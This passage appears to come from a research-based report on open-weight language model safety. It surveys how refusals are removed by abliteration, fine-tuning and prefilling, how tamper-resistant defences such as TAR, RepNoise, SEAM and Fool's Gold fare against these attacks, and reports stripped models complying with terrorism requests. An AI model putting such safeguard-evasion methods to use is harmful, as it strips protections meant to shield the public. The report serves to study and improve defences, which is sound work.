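Removing refusals usually reduces a model's general ability only slightly. Arditi and colleagues found that changes in most test scores were within the range expected from chance, with exceptions for two of the 13 models. In the experiments with Kimi K2 and the 23 other models, the largest loss on MMLU was 2.8 percentage points. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* reports average changes ranging from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 0.9 across 42 modified models. In 41 of them, refusals of harmless requests also fell significantly, which may be part of their appeal to ordinary users. The exception was a Gemma 4 model whose modification had failed.

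Truthfulness scores fall more consistently. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the largest edited model in each family that Arditi and colleagues tested scored between 1.0 and 3.5 points lower than the original. They note that a change is unsurprising because the test includes conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which a chat model might otherwise refuse to discuss.

Editing can also shift a model's judgement on matters unrelated to refusal. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, had a Gemma 4 model, a Qwen3 model and an abliterated version of each predict whether 60 Polish shares would rise or fall over the following week. Every model received the same analysts' reports, and the experiment covered 18 weeks and 21,600 predictions. The original models never refused the task, so any change in the abliterated models' predictions was a side effect of the editing.

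The edited Gemma model predicted a market rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the edited Qwen model 7.4 points more often. Both used fewer words expressing doubt when they had to criticise their own decisions. On a scale from 0 to 1, stated confidence fell by 0.008 in Gemma and rose by 0.109 in Qwen. None of the models had any real skill at predicting the market.

Fafuła registered the prediction about optimism in advance, which makes that result more credible than the others. Another registered prediction, that edited models would give very low confidence scores less often, failed because hardly any model gave such scores. The study is a preprint by one author about one task in one language, and the same third party edited both models. The shift may therefore be larger or smaller elsewhere.

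He also had to discard a full set of results and start again because the edited Gemma model came with an outdated configuration file that garbled its instructions. People who download modified models may get such errors along with the missing refusals.

### The Tech Against Terrorism pilot

In July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism published the results of a test in which it graded almost 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed. Third parties had stripped two of the open-weight models of their safety training and put them on mainstream model repositories. These two models complied with 89% and 100% of requests for help with terrorist activity.

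Each request was a single message, and the testers did not ask again after a refusal or try a jailbreak. According to the press release, Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), the pilot used only English and covered 26 of 151 types of misuse, although Hadley's article gives the total as 152. Hadley calls all the figures lower bounds, because a persistent user would get more out of a model that sometimes refuses. That reason applies mainly to the unmodified models, since the stripped ones refused few or no requests. If the answers were spread evenly across the models, each gave only about 90, and two models cannot represent the thousands available.

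Overall, the models fully refused only 57% of requests. In another 15% of answers, they opened with a refusal but then supplied the material. Rewording a request to look like it came from a researcher raised compliance from 17% to 42%. Refusal rates ranged from about 80% for explosives to about a third for some other weapons.

Claude, a closed model from Anthropic, and Falcon3, an open model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, so the unmodified open models did not do uniformly worse than the closed ones. CTC Sentinel distinguishes a model's willingness to help from the value of its help, since a model that agrees to everything may still answer badly. The 89% and 100% figures measure willingness.

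## What a developer can still do after release

After someone publishes a jailbreak for an open-weight model, its developer can release a corrected checkpoint, invoke the licence or stop distributing the model. It can also ask hosting platforms, and companies that run the model for customers, to act. These measures all depend on other people's cooperation. They therefore work best against accidental harm, such as a customer service chatbot giving dangerous advice to a distressed user, because the company running the chatbot wants to prevent that too. They do much less against people who want the harmful answers.

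### Corrected checkpoints

Tse and colleagues point out that a few open models underlie a large share of applications, so an unresolved flaw in one model can cause failures in many places. A corrected checkpoint could fix all of those applications if each application's developer adopted it.

Many people cannot adopt a correction just by downloading it, because they run a derivative, which is a version that somebody has fine-tuned, merged with another model or compressed to fit smaller hardware. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, identified more than a million links between models and their derivatives on Hugging Face in October 2025. A derivative made from a flawed checkpoint does not change when the original developer publishes a better one. Whoever made the derivative has to repeat the work on the new checkpoint,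 and its users then have to switch to the new version. A clinic that uses a medical version of an open model may wait a long time if the person who made that version no longer maintains it.

Download figures do not show how quickly people switch to a newer model. Casper and colleagues reported that people were downloading OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. Farabet and Lacombe (2026) reported in *Inside the Gemmaverse* that Google's Gemma models had passed one billion total downloads by August 2026. Neither figure separates existing users who are updating from new users and repeat downloads.

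### Licence terms

A developer can use its licence to forbid harmful uses. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) describes Meta's licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 and Google's Gemma licence as restricting use, redistribution and commercial deployment more than ordinary open-source licences do. Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) let people use and modify a model but prohibit certain harmful uses, and these prohibitions generally extend to derivatives. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (2024) reports that in January 2024, RAIL licences were the second most common type among 174,163 model repositories that had a licence.

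Other developers choose Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that this licence leaves no legal room for limits on use, although it does not expressly forbid them. The licence grants broad rights without conditions, does not require users to accept it, and gives an exhaustive list of conditions for passing the work on. On this reading, a developer that publishes an acceptable-use policy alongside the licence has little basis for enforcing the policy.

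Even when a licence restricts use, the restriction tends to disappear from the listed licence terms as people modify the model and share the results. Xu and colleagues traced 133,812 derivatives of 1,916 models whose licences contained such restrictions, and checked whether each derivative's public licence information still showed one. The derivatives were up to ten steps from the original model, where each step is a modification such as fine-tuning or compression.

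The share that did so halved every 1.31 steps. If it starts at 100%, the share after *h* steps is 2^(−*h*/1.31), or about 59% after one step and 20% after three. The researchers had enough public information to determine the status of 38% of derivatives after one step. That figure moved above and below half over the next three steps and was down to 9% by the seventh.

Xu and colleagues attribute this to the way people reuse models. A derivative inherits the original model's abilities through its weights, but the licence is text on a web page that the next uploader has to copy. They compared this with PyPI, a repository of Python software where packages list their dependencies in machine-readable form. Among packages built on strictly licensed software, average licence restrictiveness (where 1 is the most restrictive) fell to 0.42 after two steps, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 for the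 next three. The comparison is loose because the software licences concern sharing code and the model licences concern harmful uses.

Lic

ences are also often lost when developers build a model into an application. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) studied applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use models from Hugging Face. Licences written specifically for machine learning, some of which prohibit uses such as surveillance, survived only 4.2% of the moves from model to application.

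A missing label does not cancel a legal obligation, and Xu and colleagues state that they measured public evidence, not legal force. But to enforce a licence, a developer must find out who broke it and how, which is hard when the model runs on a private machine. Licences are more likely to influence a bank or a hospital, which has lawyers and a reputation to protect, than somebody planning a crime, who has already decided to ignore stronger rules. Organisations like banks and hospitals are also the ones harmed when the terms go missing, because they may break a restriction they would have respected.

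### Withdrawing a model

In April 2024, WizardLM, a team at Microsoft, published a language model called WizardLM-2 and deleted it a few hours later. The team said on Hugging Face that it had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, a required step before release. It apologised and promised to publish the model again after completing the test.

By then, several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. Microsoft had removed it from the same two sites. Android Authority found that a chat channel for WizardLM users also appeared to contain a link to several copies. Microsoft declined to comment to 404 Media.

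Hosting companies did not have to follow Microsoft's decision to withdraw the model either. OctoAI was already hosting it when Microsoft withdrew it, according to OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*. OctoAI kept it available and ran its own toxicity tests. WizardLM had released the two versions it had published by then under Apache 2.0, which allows redistribution, so the people who shared copies were probably within their rights.

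Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 because of a missed test, and none of these accounts mentions a specific danger. The case shows how fast copies spread, but not what would happen if a developer found its model was dangerous and asked everyone to delete it. Some hosts and platforms would probably comply. Casper and colleagues note that ending service can make a model much less accessible. The loss of access would mainly affect people who have not yet downloaded the model and would not search hard for it.

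Google took a much smaller step when it removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where developers can try out models. Senator Marsha Blackburn had complained that Gemma invented sexual assault allegations about her. She did not suggest that the model had been jailbroken. Google posted on 31 October 2025 that it was removing Gemma from the site "to prevent confusion", but it kept the model available through its API, VentureBeat reported. The weights also remained available for download, according to *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator’s complaint*.

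Fortune's *U.S. senator says Google AI model hallucinated sexual assault allegations about her* (2025) reports that Google said it had built Gemma for developers and researchers and did not intend it for consumers or factual questions. If so, removing Gemma from AI Studio was a reasonable response, because it closed the easiest route for people without technical skills, who may be especially likely to mistake an invented answer for a fact. Anyone who wanted to produce false stories about a politician could still use the API or a downloaded copy.

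### Removals by hosting platforms

Hugging Face can take down modified versions of a model that other people have uploaded, which the model's developer cannot do. Its content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The policy is harder to apply to the thousands of models that have only had their refusals removed, because removing a model's safeguards does not prove that somebody designed it for attacks.

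In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. Anthropic had found in September that the original model wrote working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts.

When Stokel-Walker checked in November, the same uploader still had another GLM-5.3 model without refusals on the site, although users had to accept conditions to download it. The uploader claimed the model refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Other people's models were also still there, including one whose creators said they had built it for offensive cybersecurity and tested it on writing ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

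Hugging Face may have had reasons it did not share. Security companies also use such models for authorised testing, so models built for offensive use are not always meant for crime. Andrew Arditi, whose research on refusal led to abliteration, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn". But if the rule depends on a model's intended use, and the platform judges this largely by the description, an uploader can get around the rule by giving the model a blander name.

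Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but distinguishes this from offering modified models to everyone. This distinction is a good argument for taking such models down, because doing so can deter people who would use a ready-made model but would not make one.

Platforms could also help well-meaning users by keeping licence information intact. Xu and colleagues simulated a rule that required model pages without a clear licence to declare one, with restrictive terms as the default if no earlier licence was found. In their data, public information became too poor to settle the status of at least 80% of derivatives at the seventh step. Enforcing the rule on half of the affected pages moved this point only to 8.5 steps on average. Enforcing it on 75% moved the point to about 20, with results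 ranging from eight steps to more than 30. Hugging Face would therefore have to enforce the rule quite thoroughly. Even then, users could see which uses a licence forbids, but the rule wouldn't stop anyone who ignored the licence.

### Filters run by hosting companies

A company that hosts an open model can filter its customers' traffic without the original developer's permission and respond to a new jailbreak before a corrected checkpoint exists. Tse and colleagues say that filters published alongside a model are easy to switch off but still help prevent accidental misuse and deter unsophisticated attackers.

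Hosts do not always use filters. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, audited image-editing tools on Hugging Face Spaces, a service where users can run models for others to try. Only 3% of the tools had any moderation of their output, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. In one test, researchers asked nine of the most popular tools to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture, and seven complied. Hugging Face's policies prohibit sexual images made without consent. But the lead researcher, Paul Bouchaud, said that the platform applied no safeguards and left them to individual developers, most of whom added none (IBTimes UK's *Hugging Face Exposed as Hub for AI Deepfake Nudes*).

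These were image tools, so the 3% figure cannot be applied to companies that host language models. For the study, AI Forensics also set up decoy tools that collected requests without producing any images, and received more than 1,000 submissions in a week. About 73% were sexual, and most of those were requests to undress the person in the picture. Many people asked directly, without any elaborate attempt to get around a safety system, which suggests a filter might stop them.

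Those people were misusing the tool deliberately, but even a simple filter would probably have blocked many of their requests. Some would then have gone to another site or run a model themselves, and others might have given up, but the study does not show how many would have done each. Filters at hosting companies can therefore prevent some accidental harm and some deliberate misuse by people with little skill or patience.

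### Reporting a jailbreak in a public checkpoint

Mindgard reported a jailbreak of Kimi 2.6 to Moonshot, but it is unclear what such a report can achieve once the weights are public. Mindgard said the whole process took a week and that the jailbroken model produced dangerous information on subjects including bioweapons and terrorist plots. Moonshot did not respond to Mindgard or CBS News, though it could still have changed its own service without telling anyone. Mindgard sells protection for AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in publicising weaknesses.

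Moonshot could have used the report to protect its own customers, train its next model, and warn the companies that host Kimi so they could add filters. Because the attack worked through the system instructions, advice on protecting those instructions would also have helped businesses that build products on Kimi. Most of these steps do not require a new checkpoint.

A developer does not know everyone who runs its model. Researchers can privately tell the developer and the largest hosts about a jailbreak, but they can reach every small business that runs its own copy only by publishing, which also informs attackers. Tse and colleagues suggest shared arrangements for early warning and incident response, which could at least give the main hosts time to prepare.

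Publishing a jailbreak for an open model most helps people who want to manipulate somebody else's chatbot, since anyone with a private copy of the model can remove its refusals instead. The main harm therefore falls on businesses that are slow to respond, which are also the ones that most need the warning.

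## Safeguards built to survive changes to the weights

Lasting protection for an open-weight model has to be in the weights before release and keep working after people change them. Ordinary refusal training is too easy to remove, so researchers have trained models against simulated tampering, kept dangerous material out of the training data and, most recently, tried to make a tampered model give wrong answers.

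*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) defines a durable safeguard as one that people cannot remove by modifying the weights, or can remove only with significantly more difficulty. Casper and colleagues think developers can only make removal harder, because enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard.

Anyone who claims that a safeguard is durable has to state the limits of that claim. Qi and colleagues give the example of the TL-15 rating for safes, which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert burglar with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, but doesn't cover other tools or longer attempts.

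### Training against simulated attacks

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), in which the developer simulates attacks during training. They mainly used it to suppress knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

The developer first adds an ordinary safeguard. For dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues used a method that pushes the model's activations on dangerous text towards random values. In the second phase, a program fine-tunes the model as an attacker would, for 64 steps, each a small adjustment of the weights based on a batch of examples. The program then measures how much of the safeguard survived and adjusts the pre-attack weights so that more of it survives next time. Tamirisa and colleagues repeated this cycle 750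 times.

In symbols, the developer looks for the weights *θ* that minimise

*λ*<sub>TR</sub> × E[*L*<sub>TR</sub>(attack(*θ*); *D*<sub>TR</sub>)] + *λ*<sub>retain</sub> × *L*<sub>retain</sub>(*θ*; *D*<sub>retain</sub>)

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *θ* | The weights that the developer will release |
| attack(*θ*) | The weights after a simulated attack |
| E[ ] | The average over a collection of simulated attacks |
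| *D*<sub>TR</sub> | Text about the dangerous subject |
| *L*<sub>TR</sub> | A score that is low when the safeguard has survived the attack |
| *D*<sub>retain</sub> | Harmless text |
| *L*<sub>retain</sub> | A score that is low when the model still handles harmless text well |
| *λ*<sub>TR</sub>, *λ*<sub>retain</sub> | Numbers that set how much each goal counts |

The choice of *L*<sub>TR</sub> made a large difference. Tamirisa and colleagues got better results when they rewarded uncertainty, so that the attacked model spreads its predictions evenly over many possible continuations of a dangerous text. When they instead rewarded the model for still predicting dangerous text poorly after the attack, it learned to disrupt only the first few steps of the attacker's training, and the attacker quickly recovered.

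The second score has two parts:

*L*<sub>retain</sub> = E[*L*<sub>LM</sub>(*θ*, *x*) + ‖*h*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*x*) − *h*<sub>0</sub>(*x*)‖²]

Here *x* is harmless text and *L*<sub>LM</sub> is the model's ordinary prediction error on it. The last term measures how far the model's activations on that text, *h*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*x*), have moved from *h*<sub>0</sub>(*x*), its activations with only the initial safeguard in place. Without *L*<sub>retain</sub>, a developer could get excellent tamper resistance by overwriting the weights with noise, but nobody could use the model.

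It is difficult to calculate exactly how a change to *θ* would alter the result of a whole attack, so TAR approximates the attack as a fixed shift in the weights. It computes which change would improve the attacked weights and applies that change to the original weights.

Tamirisa and colleagues then attacked the finished models with up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning, by default for 500 steps. They measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that test expert knowledge closely related to weapons without directly asking for anything hazardous. Guessing gives a score of 25%.

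| Subject | WMDP, no defence | WMDP, TAR before attacks | WMDP, TAR after attacks (average) | General knowledge, no defence | General knowledge, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

After the same attacks, models with four other defences scored between 61% and 66% on biology, so TAR looked like a large improvement. But it also lowered general-knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 percentage points. A version of TAR designed to protect refusals helped much less. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded on 63.9% of harmful requests with this version, compared with 72.5% with ordinary refusal training.

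Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that TAR resisted lightweight fine-tuning less consistently. According to Qi and colleagues, an earlier version of their paper claimed resistance to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. The current version claims resistance to hundreds of steps.

### Repeating the TAR tests

Qi and colleagues tested the TAR models its inventors had published, using only fine-tuning, the kind of attack TAR was meant to withstand. They began by repeating three of the original attacks with the original code.

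Fine-tuning is partly random, for example in the order of the training examples, so two runs of the same attack can give different results. In the original results, two of the three attacks failed completely and the third raised the biology score to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, the original results fell within the range they found, but the best run of every attack scored above 60%, close to the undefended model's score. An attacker can keep only the best run, so an average across runs makes a defence look stronger than it is.

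The attacks succeeded more consistently when the researchers replaced the original training code with a widely used public library. A small change to the training schedule had a similar effect. Someone with ordinary fine-tuning experience might try either change.

The first published TAR model scored about 25% on the biology questions in the standard test. It scored above 45% when Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama 3's usual chat format and had people or GPT-4o read the answers. They had not changed any weights, so the model had evidently kept some of the knowledge that TAR was supposed to suppress.

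The TAR team had meanwhile found that biology material had contaminated its harmless training text and released a corrected model. The new model did not score higher in the chat format, but it often gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?"

The corrected model also did badly on tasks outside biology. Its score fell from 65.7% to 55.0% on MMLU, a broad exam test, and fell further on mathematical word problems, from 74.4% to 4.8%, and on a programming test, from 54.7% to 21.1%. Training in one safeguard had apparently weakened another, since the model complied with 32.2% of harmful requests in one general test, compared with 22.2% for the original Llama model.

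Qi and colleagues found similar problems with Representation Noising (RepNoise), which trains a model so that its activations on harmful material resemble random noise. Its inventors had reported that a protected model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, but their code always presented the examples in the same order. When Qi and colleagues randomized the order, the most successful of five attacks made the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected one in two of the three configurations.

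These defences may still make attacks harder for some people. Qi and colleagues also see value in safeguards that survive only harmless fine-tuning, since people can weaken a model's refusals by accident. Results against determined attackers are much less encouraging. Casper and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that a defence's inventors often report that it resists thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When other people tested such defences, the best lasted only several hundred training steps.

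### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Removing a model's refusals cannot recover knowledge the model never learned. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by filtering text related to biological threats out of the training data. The researchers came from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

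The filter had two stages. The first checked each document for technical terms from a list that a Llama model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the dangerous subject. About 92% of the main training documents contained too few of these terms to need another check and stayed in. The rest could go to a classifier, which judged whether each one concerned the dangerous subject or only shared its vocabulary. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training the model.

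For most of the training data, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list had flagged, about 8.4% of the total. This also removed harmless biology, but the team preferred removing too much to removing too little. For one version of the model, they used the classifier on the last part of the data, which restored many flagged documents.

*Deep Ignorance* describes several models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For some of them, text related to biological threats was filtered out of the training data. These filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tasks. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times what the other defences in the comparison withstood.

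This is the strongest tamper-resistance result in this section, but it comes from the team's own tests on small models. The researchers did not try to match the best models of that size, and they trained only until the unfiltered version answered half of the WMDP biology questions correctly. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, would need stricter filters.

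The attack used 300 million tokens, only about 0.05% of the amount used to train the model. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning cost about $200. Its author knew of no rigorous study of how this cost changes with model size. If the estimate is roughly right, money would not stop many attackers. Collecting hundreds of millions of tokens of relevant text could be the larger obstacle, although Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much this would hinder attackers.

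O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt, for instance after a search tool had retrieved it. Someone who has the right text may therefore not need to fine-tune the model. This is a serious limitation, because many people now connect models to search tools. Finding the right sources still takes some expertise, and a model without knowledge of a subject may be worse at searching for them, though Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

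O'Brien and colleagues used circuit breaking, a form of training that redirects a model's activations when it processes harmful material, to make the filtered models less able to use dangerous information in a prompt. But none of the defences they tested withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and also supplied the information.

Filtering probably works better against some dangers than others. Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies available in early 2026 that it can remove knowledge of a whole scientific field fairly durably. It is less effective against narrow scientific topics or general tendencies such as toxic language. Cybersecurity is especially difficult because a model that helps defend computer systems needs much of the knowledge an attacker would use.

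The result for OpenAI's gpt-oss was less favourable than for the *Deep Ignorance* models. According to Casper and colleagues, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) found one implementation of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss. That study was mainly a worst-case fine-tuning test, in which OpenAI trained the model towards dangerous capabilities. Casper and colleagues note that model cards often omit how much data a developer filtered and how much computing it used to do so, so outsiders cannot tell whether the filter was too weak or the method works less well on larger models.

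A developer must also decide to filter the data before training the model. If it discovers the danger afterwards, it has to train again from the beginning, so filtering is far less flexible than a safeguard that can be added to a finished model.

### Attacks that need no fine-tuning

TAR's inventors assumed that an attacker would fine-tune the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested abliteration and prefilling, two easier attacks that require no training. In prefilling, the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer and lets the model continue.

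SEAM, a defence that was tested alongside TAR, is supposed to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. It trains the model until the gradient for learning harmful answers and the gradient for learning harmless ones point in roughly opposite directions. An attacker who moves the weights towards harmful answers then makes the model worse at everything else. Abliteration does not follow either gradient, so SEAM offers little protection against it.

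The table shows how often a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters gave a harmful answer before and after abliteration.

| Test set | Ordinary refusal training | With SEAM | With TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |

Kuo and colleagues summarise their results, which include smaller models, as a rise in the rate from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. TAR on HarmBench is an exception, because its rate was already 29% before any attack. Prefilling alone had a much smaller effect on these models.

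In the rates after abliteration, a request counts as successful if any of 96 differently edited copies of the model complied. An attacker with a private copy can try that many, but someone who makes only one edit will do worse. On BeaverTails, a single edit chosen in advance succeeded on 58% of requests with SEAM and 6% with TAR.

TAR appears much more resistant than SEAM, but its figures are inconsistent. Elsewhere in the paper, TAR's HarmBench rate after the same search is 77% instead of 33%, and a separate experiment gives 83% on BeaverTails instead of 26%. The model with TAR also scored only 47.4% on MMLU, against 68.0% without it, so some of its apparent resistance may come from the model being less capable. Kuo and colleagues trained their own versions of both defences, and versions tuned by the inventors might behave differently.

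They also proposed a defence, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which simulates abliteration during training much as TAR simulates fine-tuning. In the separate experiment, ART reduced the success rate of abliteration from 99% to 65%, but fine-tuning still succeeded about 77% of the time. Adding ART to TAR lowered both rates, but abliteration still succeeded 67% of the time and fine-tuning 43%.

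*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, reports the same weakness in other models, including SafeLM, a small model whose developers built in safety during the first phase of training, and a small Llama model with a safeguard meant to make harmful fine-tuning self-defeating. The researchers combined hostile system prompts with prefilling and, separately, suppressed refusal inside the model. Harmful answers increased substantially. The paper recommends that developers test models at the level of prompts, activations and weights before release.

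Kuo and colleagues conclude that robust protection will require removing the harmful knowledge itself. This favours filtering over SEAM and the refusal version of TAR, because abliteration cannot bring out facts that a model never learned. But filtering does not stop a model from using harmful information supplied in the prompt.

### Making a tampered model unreliable

In *Fool's Gold* (2026), Mark Russinovich of Microsoft Azure instead assumes that attackers will succeed in removing the refusals. He trains models to give fluent but wrong answers to dangerous requests after someone has abliterated them. Computer security has long used similar tricks, such as fake documents left for an intruder to steal. If many answers are wrong and the attacker cannot tell which, acting on any of them may waste a lot of time and money.

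The training simulates abliteration and rewards the model for flawed answers only during that simulation. Other parts of the training keep the unmodified model close to its original behaviour, including its refusals. Russinovich first used a harmless marker phrase to test whether a model could learn to behave differently after an attack. The model produced the phrase in 0.55% of its answers before abliteration and in 99.98% afterwards.

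In the full method, the developer first trains the model on examples of flawed answers. The developer then repeatedly abliterates the current version, samples its answers, and trains it to prefer those with a fatal flaw. A flaw is fatal if the procedure fails as written and a layperson would not know why. GPT-4.1 judged the answers.

Russinovich tested eight models on chemical and biological hazards and made a new attack for each defended model, so that the defence could not succeed just because an old attack no longer fitted the model. Seven met the criteria he had set in advance. After abliteration, between 51% and 90% of their answers contained a fatal flaw, 27 to 84 percentage points more than in abliterated models without the defence.

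The comparison with undefended models matters because a stripped model may already get a lot wrong. With the defense, the rate of fatally flawed answers rose from 45.2% to 72.6% for gpt-oss-20b and from 1.8% to 85.7% for Google's Gemma 4. The one model that failed the criteria, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, reached only 20.2%.

An attacker can also ask the same question many times and compare the answers. With 64 answers per request, Russinovich could reconstruct a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of requests on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, 25% on Gemma 4 and 62.5% on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. He used only 24 requests per model in this test, so the lowest figure represents two requests. On the 27-billion-parameter model, the defence offers little protection against an attacker who asks repeatedly.

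Russinovich also tried to undo the defence by training a defended model to comply, without rewarding correct answers. Over half of its answers still contained fatal flaws, but this attacker could not tell whether the answers were correct. Russinovich's main claim does not cover anyone with an independent source of correct information, such as an expert who can fill in the missing details.

Russinovich also says that the method does nothing against a jailbreak that works on the unmodified model, and that it fails if an undefended version of the same model is public, because an attacker can use that version instead. A developer would therefore have to apply the method before the first release. A wrong procedure may still be unsafe, and he says that safe deployment would need stronger control over the false content than he has shown.

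All of these results come from the inventor's own tests. Other attempts to teach models falsehoods about dangerous subjects, including one by O'Brien and colleagues, have had trouble working at scale. Fool's Gold may be more practical because it trains a general habit instead of individual false facts, but TAR also looked strong before other researchers tested it.

### What would count as durable

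A developer that calls a safeguard durable should say which kinds of tampering it covers and how much computing, data and time the testers had. The tests should include fine-tuning, abliteration, prefilling and combinations of them. For a filtered model, testers should also supply dangerous information in the prompt. They should repeat the attacks, and the developer should report the worst outcome as well as the average. At least some of the testers should be independent and know how the defence works.

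The model must also remain useful, and TAR's results in mathematics showed that one broad exam score is not enough to establish this. *TamperTest*, a framework for comparing defences, measures both safety and general ability throughout a fine-tuning attack, whereas most tests measure them only before and after. An attacker can stop at any point, so a model that becomes harmful halfway through and useless by the end could pass a test that examined only the final version.

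"Significantly harder" to remove should also mean hard enough to change what people can do. Removing Llama 3's refusals cost under $2.50, so even if a defence made this a hundred times more expensive, it would still cost less than $250. Because one person can upload the modified model for everyone else, a durable safeguard has to withstand the most capable person willing to do so.

According to the evidence Casper and colleagues collected, no major open release had publicly met this standard by March 2026. They found that the technical reports for most leading open-weight models did not mention tampering tests. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) had also found no sign in public disclosures that developers were comprehensively testing their models with the safeguards removed. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open model, gpt-oss, whose developer had tested it with fine-tuning attacks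 before release. Those tests measured how dangerous the model could become, not how long a safeguard would last.

Later releases do not seem to have changed this. Russinovich wrote in August 2026 that abliterated versions of essentially every popular open model appear within days of release.

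## Testing a model as if its safeguards were already gone

If people upload abliterated copies of an open model within days of its release, its developer needs to find out what the model can do once it no longer refuses. The developer learns little about misuse from the original's refusal rate.

The refusal rate of a hosted model is useful because every user gets the version that refuses. Published weights can't be recalled, so developers have to decide whether to release them based on what would remain after tampering, which is mainly the model's knowledge and skill. An open model's refusal rate still matters to a school that runs the model unmodified, but it doesn't show that the release is safe if someone wants to misuse it.

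*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* shows how differently a model can score before and after its safeguards are removed. On a test made up of long questions about how to create a biological threat, the released version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored zero because it refused to answer. OpenAI then trained a copy to comply and to do better at biology, and that copy scored higher than the estimate of about 20% for human experts.

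Few developers had published anything similar. According to *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, a July 2025 paper by FAR.AI researchers, Meta generally gave no figures for the dangerous capabilities of its Llama models. Alibaba had reported a brief refusal test for Qwen 2.5, and DeepSeek had reported no safety tests for R1.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. It assumed the attacker had technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train it a good deal further. Most people who remove refusals have far fewer resources.

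The researchers worked on a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models. They first rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to 0% without reducing its general ability. They also trained one copy on biology with specialist material and a web browser, and another on cybersecurity with hacking exercises. OpenAI published only a general description of this training and kept the modified weights private.

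The researchers compared the results with those of three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking) and o3, a model hosted by OpenAI. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. A model reaches High in biology if it could give novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat.

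The four tests use different questions and formats, so the expert scores in this table are comparable only within a row.

| Biology test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions about biological threats | 20% | Higher | Lower | About equal to all three |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 80% | Lower | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
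| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | Lower | Lower | Slightly better than DeepSeek |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 36% | Lower | Lower | Significantly better than all three |

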